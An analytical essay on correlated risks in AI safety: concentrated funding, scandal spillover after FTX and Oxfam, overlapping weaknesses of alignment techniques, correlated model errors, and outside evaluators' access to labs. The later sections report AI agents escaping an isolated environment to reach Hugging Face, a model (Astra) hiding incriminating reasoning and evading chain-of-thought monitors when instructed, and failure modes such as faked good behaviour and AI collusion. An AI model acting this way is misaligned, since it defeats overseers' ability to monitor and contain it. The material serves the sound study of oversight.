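Coefficient Giving itself argues that AI safety needs more large funders. It says it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it is glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such research. Some policy groups also need donors who add to their credibility, such as European donors for a European group or conservative donors for a conservative one. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source. An extra dollar from someone else can therefore allow Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, to add another dollar without exceeding that limit.

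It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Good Ventures spends on AI safety. This estimate deserves some caution because the organisation wants to attract donors. It is plausible, though, because Good Ventures declines to fund some kinds of work, which leaves good projects in those areas without money.

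A dominant funder can also influence organisations that it has not turned down. If a charity's leaders consider what Coefficient Giving will think before they choose a project, their judgement, much like that of Roll's mortgage traders, is no longer independent.

The main argument for one expert funder is that few people can evaluate grants well. In late November 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people investigating grants for technical AI safety, and they handled more than $140 million that year. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants seriously. New foundations would probably hire some of them away from existing ones, and would make worse decisions at first. They would also have to spend time finding out what the others were funding. Tuna says that donors are reluctant to start their own foundations, and that she and Moskovitz always intended Coefficient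 Giving's research to serve other donors too.

Another objection is that having more funders makes it easier for a harmful project to find support. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving such a project, and they judge independently, at least one of five funders approves it 41% of the time, and at least one of fifteen 79% of the time. Having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, five funders all reject it only 0.2% of the time. Which effect matters more depends on how much damage a bad project can do. A badly conceived AI safety project could do serious damage, so large funders have good reason to share information about projects they turned down.

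These arguments mostly concern judgement, which a movement can diversify without diversifying its money. If Anthropic's seven founders each set up a foundation, seven sets of programme officers would assess grantees, but all seven foundations would get most of their money from the same shares. Conversely, Coefficient Giving now advises more than 20 donors on AI safety, so gifts from different fortunes can reflect the same errors.

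## Scandal and loss of trust

Organisations with different funders can still share a reputation. If the head of one charity commits fraud or covers up abuse, donors may stop giving to others that did nothing wrong, officials may stop meeting their staff, and good recruits may look elsewhere. FTX's collapse exposed effective altruism to this danger as well as to the loss of grants. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's most famous supporter, and people who had never taken his money also called themselves effective altruists.

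### Judging a movement by one member

Thinking less of a whole group after one member's misconduct can be reasonable. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that a movement is badly governed. If it is, 30% of its organisations are hiding serious misconduct; if not, 2% are. The chance that any one organisation is hiding misconduct is therefore 4.8%. If the donor inspects one organisation at random and finds misconduct, the chance that the movement is badly governed rises to about 63%, and the chance of misconduct at each of the other organisations rises to about 20%, even though the donor has not inspected them.

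News rarely comes from random inspections, though. A movement of a hundred organisations would have two offenders on average even with good governance, so a report that one exists should hardly change the donor's 4.8% estimate. Journalists write only about the guilty organisation, so readers who treat the story as a random sample will be far too suspicious of the rest.

Depositors have a similar problem when they cannot see which banks have made bad loans, and may withdraw from sound banks as well as weak ones. Voyager's customers left faster after Celsius froze withdrawals, although in that case their suspicion was right. Better information helps in both settings. If an inspector catches nine in ten offenders, never accuses the innocent and finds nothing wrong with an organisation, the donor's 20% estimate falls to about 2%, which is lower than before the scandal.

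When a scandal breaks, politicians, celebrities and partner organisations have a reason to leave early that donors lack, because staying may look like approval. A run can ruin a sound bank by forcing it to sell its loans at low prices, whereas losing donors forces a charity to shrink but does not make the accusations against it true.

### Investors after the Skandia scandal

In *Undeserved Loss* (2009), Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve studied how a scandal at the Swedish financial company Skandia affected other firms. Skandia's chief executive and board lost their jobs, and investors took money out of funds that had no part in the scandal. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the managers of these funds who suffered large outflows did not earn lower returns afterward. Some investors who left when the press coverage was at its worst may have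 missed better-than-average returns.

The investors therefore do not seem to have been detecting bad managers. This does not quite prove that the loss was undeserved, since a dishonest fund can report normal returns for years, but nobody appears to have found dishonesty in these funds.

Skandia itself took three years to recover. Greve writes in *The Skandia Scandal* that each press mention of the affair caused customers to withdraw money from the company. Either more people were hearing about it or more were losing patience. Either way, the damage depends on how long the story stays in the news, which an innocent firm can do little to change.

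### Donors after the Oxfam scandal

In February 2018 the British press reported that staff of the aid charity Oxfam had paid prostitutes during a relief mission in Haiti. According to UK Fundraising's *Direct debits cancelled as Oxfam Haiti scandal gathers pace* (2018), donors cancelled 1,270 direct debits between the Saturday and the Monday, compared with an average of 600 a month. A few people responded by giving, and Oxfam received 78 single gifts on the Tuesday, more than usual.

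The losses continued for months. Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018) reported that by July, Oxfam GB had lost as many regular givers in six months as it normally lost in a year. If it normally lost 600 a month, that is about 7,200 cancellations instead of 3,600, and only a third of the extra ones came in the first weekend. Nicola Tallett, Oxfam's director of fundraising, admitted that in March she and her colleagues had wrongly assumed that everyone who would react already had. Oxfam later announced £16 million of cuts.

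Researchers disagree about how far the damage reached beyond Oxfam. Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* describes a crisis that quickly spread to other international aid charities. Some of them had misconduct of their own. At Save the Children, which put its losses at around £67 million, whistleblowers revealed complaints of sexual harassment and inappropriate behaviour against former senior staff. Much of the apparent guilt by association may have been misconduct that several charities had in common and that the Oxfam scandal encouraged people to report.

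Three in ten of the more than 1,000 British residents surveyed for Advantage Market Research's *New research shows three in ten people now less willing to donate* (2018) said that publicity about the scandal had made them less willing to give to non-governmental organisations. Stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour, however. Of 800 British charity staff who answered a survey by the software company Blackbaud that summer, 65% said that their charity's income had risen since 2017. Many of those charities might have grown faster without the scandal, but the result is hard to reconcile with donors abandoning charities in general.

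The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* reported that the share of people in Britain who considered charities trustworthy had dropped below half for the first time, and that 21% considered them untrustworthy. The Oxfam scandal was one of several causes. British charities had also faced criticism for aggressive fundraising and for the collapse of the children's charity Kids Company.

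In Australia, a contributor to the Devpolicy Blog tested whether people connected Oxfam with other organisations. A polling company asked one group how much they trusted non-governmental organisations, and asked 500 other people the same question with Oxfam among three examples. Naming Oxfam made no statistically significant difference. But a fall of four or five percentage points could easily go undetected in a group of 500, and naming Oxfam would also make no difference if everybody already had it in mind.

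In *No global crisis of trust*, Chapman, Hornsey and Gillespie (2021) analysed far more data, using answers from 294,176 people in 31 countries over nine consecutive years of the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey. After allowing for differences between countries, they found a small increase in trust in non-governmental organisations and no sign that scandals at individual organisations had damaged the whole sector. This finding is compatible with the British figures, because an average over so many countries could hide a sharp fall in trust in one country or in aid charities alone.

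Even a real fall in trust may reduce donations less than one would expect. Chapman's team combined 42 studies of trust and giving, with 81,604 participants, and found that people who trust more give more, but the relationship is modest.

Nonprofits seem to suffer more than companies for the same offence. Hornsey, Mangan and colleagues (2020), in *The moral disillusionment model of organisational transgressions*, found that people react more negatively to ethical lapses by nonprofits, which they regard as a force for good. A movement that claims to do more good than ordinary charities might face an even harsher reaction.

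Some of the people who leave a disgraced organisation go to its competitors. *Organizational Wrongdoing as the “Foundational” Grand Challenge* notes that after the sexual abuse scandals in the Catholic Church, some members gave up religion and others joined more extreme congregations. A donor who leaves Oxfam can likewise give to another aid charity, so one organisation's scandal can raise another's income. This happens only if the donor sees the second organisation as a real alternative.

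### Members of the movement after FTX

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, surveyed the community with the Centre for Effective Altruism in December 2022. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the community and its norms, the organisations that run it, or their leaders. Satisfaction fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, but the average remained positive. Part of the evidence comes from respondents' memories of how satisfied they were before the crisis, and the crisis may have altered those memories.

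Satisfaction had not recovered a year later. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) put the average at 6.77 out of 10 around the end of 2023, compared with 6.99 just after FTX failed. In the same survey, Rethink Priorities found that trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further, while the change for 80,000 Hours was too small to be sure of. Of the respondents, 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had in response to FTX, and 26% disagreed. The survey also found that 41% thought the movement had a leadership vacuum, and 22% disagreed.

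FTX may not have caused all of the later decline. These figures can also understate the harm, because they come from people who stayed. If a fifth of members rate their satisfaction at 3 and the rest at 8, the average is 7. If the unhappy fifth then leave, the average rises to 8. The surveys cannot show how many people left the movement or decided not to join it, and losing good recruits would matter much more than 0.2 points of satisfaction.

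Large donors were easier to observe, and they did not abandon the movement. Open Philanthropy kept growing and attracted other donors. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicted that tens of billions of dollars would reach a movement that FTX had "nearly discredited". Most of this money comes from the rise in AI companies' value, though, and the same donors might have given sooner or more without the scandal. It also isn't evidence of how people who used to give a few hundred dollars a year responded.

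### What the public noticed

Most Americans had not heard of effective altruism before or after FTX failed. A YouGov poll suggested that about one in five were familiar with it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that researchers who checked whether respondents knew the term put the figure at 3%, or about 1% by a stricter test. Their polls from May 2022 to October 2023 showed no dramatic increase in familiarity, though a small one would be hard to detect.

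In one of the surveys summarised in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, only 13 of the 233 people who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when explaining what it was or where they had first heard of it. These questions were not designed to find people whose opinion had changed. Someone who discovered effective altruism at university in 2018 and was disgusted by FTX in 2022 would have had no reason to mention FTX in either answer.

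Attitudes among people who knew of the movement stayed positive on average. They were about one and a half standard deviations lower among those who also knew about FTX, although that estimate is very uncertain. The scandal did little harm to the movement's reputation with the general public, mainly because the public wasn't paying attention. Legislators, journalists, philosophers and potential large donors are much more likely to have followed the scandal, and they have more influence over the movement's work than the general public does.

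Netflix has released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About “The Altruists”*, the blogger Scott Alexander called it one of the few times that television has portrayed effective altruism. Many viewers will first learn about the movement from a story about fraud.

### The label in 2025 and 2026

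Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that the new name suited a funder that now advises many donors. Tuna gave Stanford PACS the same reason. This reason is credible, because a name associated with one couple's philanthropy could put off other donors.

Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records that Open Philanthropy granted $88,240 in April 2024 for experiments on how the public responds to different branding of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves much more attention. In September 2026 Berger told Smith that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" and had taken many reputational hits. He still endorsed the goal of using reason and evidence to help others.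 He said that many of his staff come from outside the movement, and that Coefficient Giving continues to fund much of its infrastructure.

By then the label had become a political target. The Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" on social media. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes the post as the start of a feud between the movement and the Trump White House. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an editorial reprinted from *The Economist*, quotes the secretary of war's phrase "defective altruism". It says the administration fears the movement will slow AI down, and has quarrelled with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models.

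Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic widened the attack. On 8 September he announced his departure on X and called for a pause in AI research. Prominent Democrats, AI executives and people in AI safety quoted his post, and right-wing commentators began to suspect a campaign. The blogger DataRepublican recounts in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* how they traced the funding, named nonprofits such as METR, and kept finding the label "Effective Altruism" among those calling for a slowdown.

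Many of the connections are real, since several AI safety groups share funders and former colleagues. But they are weak evidence of a coordinated campaign, because nobody manages the movement's funding as a whole and its members disagree about whether to slow AI down. Critics on the left generalise in the same way. The New Republic's article treats Moskovitz, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as patrons of one movement, although it concedes that Musk's and Thiel's giving fits the philosophy less well. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire the movement, told the Associated Press in *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* that AI safety is one part of effective altruism and, in his view, not the majority.

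None of these attacks depended on new misconduct. Critics objected to what some effective altruists want for AI, and the shared label let them extend the objection to others. FTX probably made this easier by giving people who knew little else about the movement a reason to distrust it. A shared name can also spread credit. *The Economist* praised effective altruists' record of predicting rapid AI progress, and Berger thinks that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI safety have aged well.

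### Which AI safety work depends on trust

A scandal at one effective altruist organisation would probably do little harm to the income of charities that outsiders do not associate with it. Charities with the same leaders, funders or name would lose more, and journalists and officials could distrust them for years. The harm would fall unevenly on the different kinds of AI safety work that Coefficient Giving funds. Tuna told Stanford PACS that its grants pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, journalism, research on misbehaving AI systems, policy think tanks and the training of new staff for government, universities and charities.

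| Work | Whose trust it needs | Likely harm from a scandal elsewhere in the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research with published methods and code | Funders and recruits | Small, because other researchers can check the results |
| Tests and investigations inside AI companies | The company, and readers who cannot repeat the work | Moderate |
| Journalism about AI | Readers and sources | Moderate, or large if it looks like a funder's campaign |
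| Policy advice | Officials and legislators | Large |
| Placing people in government jobs | Employers and applicants | Large under a hostile administration |

These ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured the effects. Policy advice is the most exposed because officials can ignore a think tank without reading its reports, and a link to effective altruism gives them a quick reason. Ten think tanks with different proposals would offer little protection if a minister refused to meet anyone connected with the movement.

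Investigations are more vulnerable to a loss of trust than technical papers, because a sceptic can rerun a paper's experiment without trusting whoever paid for it. Redwood Research and METR could examine the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave them access, and outsiders cannot repeat the work. Readers have to trust the investigators, and Redwood receives grants from Coefficient Giving. An accusation that the investigators belong to a political network could lead people to dismiss their findings even if every finding was correct.

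### New names and separate brands

A new name helps with people who pay little attention. A voter who dislikes effective altruism probably has no opinion about Coefficient Giving, and a scientist can accept its grant for vaccine research without seeming to join a movement. The name also describes the organisation more accurately than a label many of its staff would not use.

The change of name has not fooled anyone who looks closely, and the attacks of 2026 came after it. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* describes Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy as part of a small group of aligned organisations to which the new AI millionaires are likely to turn. Longterm Wiki's page on the branding grant links to more than 2,600 other grants from the same funder, so a hostile reader can find the recipients in minutes.

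Separating projects is more useful when they differ in more than name. Effective Ventures agreed to repay FTX's estate for money received by a group of projects that shared one legal structure. Projects with their own boards, accounts and legal identities would not be liable for one another's grants in the same way. Outsiders could also inspect each one individually, which would let donors tell a sound organisation from a guilty one.

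Separate brands that conceal a shared funder or shared leadership only delay the damage from a scandal. If a journalist revealed that ten seemingly independent organisations were connected, donors would revise their opinion of all ten and wonder why nobody had told them. Dropping a shared label can also hurt the organisations that keep it. If those with the best records leave first, the average record of the rest gets worse, and outsiders have better grounds for judging them by the label. Coefficient Giving still funds much of the infrastructure that keeps the label, so a scandal there would affect it despite its new name.

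## A sharp turn in AI progress

Separate names and accounts can keep one organisation's scandal from spreading, but they don't protect against mistaken beliefs that several organisations share. Two AI safety groups with different funders and no common leaders may both expect that AI will keep improving at roughly its present speed and working much as it does now, and that AI companies will keep letting outsiders examine their systems.

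Three changes could upset expectations about AI progress. Progress could become much faster, it could stall and cause investment to fall, or companies could change how they build and train their systems. Each change would cause some bets to fail and make others more valuable. How many bets would fail together depends partly on how much the main safety techniques have in common.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

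No known technique makes an AI system reliably safe, so developers combine several. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power plants rely on it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that layering current techniques, all of them flawed, can protect much better than using any one alone. As the earlier example of three safeguards showed, this works well only if the layers rarely fail together.

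To find out how much the weaknesses of real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
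- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, uses the combined result to train a stronger system, and repeats the process.

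They then chose seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They reasoned about each of the 49 combinations of technique and failure mode using the research literature and how the technique works.

| Condition | Techniques it would undermine | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
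| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
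| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

For example, human feedback breaks down once a system is far more capable than people, because raters can no longer tell whether its statements are true. Debate might also fail, because people may be unable to judge a debate between such systems, just as gorillas could not judge one between humans.

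The cheapest techniques, which are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, fit the way companies already train their models, but they have nearly all the same weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these, but they would be expensive or produce less capable systems, so companies have little reason to adopt them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could adopt them. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness that both clearly have is the last one in the table. However, they knew of no state-of-the-art system that used debate.

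They call their analysis exploratory, and some of their verdicts are inconsistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception and collusion, but elsewhere they write that it may be prone to both. They also describe sudden or extreme progress as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but mark it as unclear in the table. The judgements come from two people who worked closely together, and nobody seems to have published a second set to compare with theirs.

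The table gives all three techniques the same mark, which can also exaggerate how much their failures overlap. Human feedback fails if AI becomes far more capable than people, however gradually. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are most at risk if one generation is so much better than the last that the older system cannot supervise the newer one. Slow progress to a very high level might therefore defeat only human feedback.

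In other ways, the exercise may understate the danger. It covers only the conditions that Dung and Mai thought of, and it does not estimate how likely any of them is. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and government rules, which they expect to help because these work differently from training techniques, though some of these measures rely on shared assumptions of their own.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

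AI feedback relies on one model to judge another, and weak-to-strong training may do so too. A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

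Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models also mostly miss the trickiest questions, which may explain part of their similarity. But if a safety check misses the same problems as the system it is checking, the trickiness of those problems doesn't make the check any more useful.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are, adjusting for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement and score 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions rather than 1%. Goel and colleagues refined this score to count different wrong answers as disagreement, and found that errors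 became more similar as models became more capable.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model gained more when its supervisor was less like it. If leading models keep becoming more alike, the technique may work less well.

The average correlation between AI models' errors can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46. At that correlation, a Gaussian copula, the kind of statistical model that rating agencies used for mortgage securities, predicts far fewer joint failures. It needed a correlation of 0.88 to match the observed number. The gap between predicted and observed failures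 remained with only one model from each company, but it depends on 16 questions, some of which might have wrong official answers.

Voting among models has a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Some combinations of models are more promising. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when models acted as judges, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for a leading model and a model with freely downloadable weights. By the formula for the effective number of bets, the first pair is worth about 1.4 independent judges and the second about 1.9, although the second pair includes a less accurate judge. The best models are also not always the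 most alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90.

These studies mostly used questions with known answers, and answering those is very different from catching an AI system that is hiding something. The results are still a reason not to count three AI monitors as three independent safeguards.

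### Much faster progress

Much AI safety work assumes that people will have time to understand each generation of systems before the next one arrives. If that is wrong, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and perhaps debate could fail together, and human feedback would fail once systems became too capable for people to judge their output. Slower projects, such as a five-year doctorate in AI safety or a campaign for a law that takes four years to pass, would also fail because they would finish too late.

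Investigators would also have to depend more on AI. The three researchers who examined the July attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. If AI systems produced even more material, investigators would read a smaller share of it themselves.

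Representation engineering would survive a sharp turn if Dung and Mai are right that it does not depend on the speed or level of progress. Containment would become more valuable, because a company can isolate a system whose behaviour it does not yet trust. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's behaviour. But its agents reached Hugging Face from an environment meant to isolate them, so OpenAI now advises against relying on isolation alone.

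Fast progress would also put pressure on companies' voluntary promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had revised its safety policy and would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. A promise with that condition is weakest when several companies are close together and progress is fast. Similarly, FTT, the token Alameda used as collateral, was likely to lose its value just when a lender needed it.

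Other events of 2026 are more encouraging. OpenAI paused some of its training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It and other leading companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord committed OpenAI to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These examples show that companies will sometimes accept a delay that no law requires, but not how long a company would wait while a rival kept going.

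Companies' promises can fail together when each depends on rivals keeping theirs. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of abandoning a promise, the chance that all five do so is 0.001%. If the others would all follow the first to abandon it, the chance is 41%. This resembles a bank run more than anything in the discussion of funders does, because a company that keeps its promise after its rivals abandon theirs may lose customers to them. A law already in force would hold better, since one company's decision to break it would not release the others from it.

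### A stall and a fall in investment

A stall in AI progress would make donors whose wealth is in AI companies poorer. It would also embarrass people who had predicted rapid progress, and could make officials suspicious of their next warning. Organisations that had recruited staff and donors by saying that time was short would find it harder to keep them.

If AI progress slowed, research on today's systems would keep much of its value, because companies would go on selling those systems and researchers would have time to catch up. Work that needs many years would gain most. Legislators could write rules for a technology that no longer changed every few months, though they might lose interest in it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification would also have a better chance, because they would no longer have to keep up with rapidly improving rivals.

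However, lower investment could push companies towards less transparent systems. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that business customers were already complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. Studies of one alternative design have found it can match standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. A company short of money would have a strong reason to adopt it, although safety researchers fear it will make AI reasoning harder to read.

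### A change in how companies build AI systems

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can search this text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that this can work far better than watching only a model's actions and final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent groups, called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

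Companies now rely on models' written reasoning to monitor their own systems, investigators rely on it to reconstruct incidents, and evaluators rely on it to look for deception. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack. These safety projects have different staff and purposes, but all of them would be less effective if the written reasoning stopped revealing models' intentions.

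In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it avoided detection when OpenAI told it to.

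OpenAI also reported that Astra was better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed it to try, but this ability may have contributed to the lower flag rate. If the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, a model that revealed less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. For example, a monitor that caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's would flag the second half as often, even if both misbehaved equally. The other tests, in which Astra was better at respecting security boundaries, are therefore important evidence that its behaviour really improved.

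Part of the concern was Astra's design. A standard model passes text through all its layers to produce each written step of reasoning, then feeds that step back in to produce the next. A looped model passes information through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass does some of the reasoning without producing text that people can read.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several experts whom Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. As with LTCM's trades, the risk would come partly from imitation. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, since rivals can train their own models on it.

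Models' reasoning may become less readable even without a new design. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki et al. (2026) at OpenAI studied two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and data generated by other models could increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Much faster progress could therefore weaken this safeguard while overwhelming the techniques that depend on human judgement.

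If written reasoning became unreliable, isolating models and monitoring their actions would still work to some extent. The most direct substitute would be interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It would be a useful hedge because it would become more valuable as reading a model's reasoning became less so, provided that it could cope with the new designs. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that interpretability has so far seen little use in commercial systems. It could not take over quickly unless developers had prepared it in advance.

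### Evaluators and their access to companies

Outside evaluators need AI companies' cooperation to examine unreleased systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to internal models, including their written reasoning, and had to approve any confidential information it published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, so evaluators need to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound, since a company's own staff use its most capable models before the public.

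In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with restrictions on publishing what employees say |
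| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company often had a say over who joined the assessment teams. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that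 it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly how the restrictions limited its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

The four assessors use different methods, so one may well notice something that another misses. But all four need OpenAI's permission, and if the company withdrew it, their work there would stop at the same time. A change in how models reason could also affect Apollo's work even if access continued, because one of Apollo's questions is whether written reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion.

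Other kinds of scrutiny would continue after a loss of access. Researchers could still test released models and read public documents, and employees could still report misconduct. Courts can order companies to hand over records. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, while evaluators inside a company could find a problem earlier.

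### Work for short and long timelines

People who work on AI safety have to guess how much time they have. Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. During 2026 the medians of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, moved earlier, while one median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later. Forecasters may define the milestones differently, so these shifts do not always contradict each other, but a movement that followed only one source would have reached a very different conclusion about how to use its time than one that followed only the other.

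Asking several AI models for a forecast would be a poor way to settle the matter. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three older models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from a different study with different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

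In principle, work for short timelines and work for long timelines should offset each other's risks. Monitoring today's systems helps mainly if dangerous AI arrives soon, and training students or building institutions helps mainly if it arrives later. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive soon or late, each project has a 20% chance of success if AI arrives when the project's founders expect and a 5% chance otherwise, and one success is enough.

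| Portfolio of ten projects | Chance of at least one success if AI arrives soon | If it arrives late | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for short timelines | 89% | 40% | 65% |
| Five for each | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With only two projects, the same comparison gives 23% and 24%, so the mixture hardly matters. Mixing becomes valuable when a movement has many projects, because the eighth or ninth project of one kind adds little if the others are already likely to succeed. In the ten-project example, putting all the projects into short timelines beats an even split only if the chance that AI arrives soon is above about 70%, so a modest change in a forecast is a weak reason to abandon one kind of work.

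The two kinds of work also cannot easily replace each other. If forecasts shorten and a movement stops training students, it cannot recover the missing years when forecasts lengthen again. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve for conditions that have not arrived, and the same reasoning applies to people and institutions.

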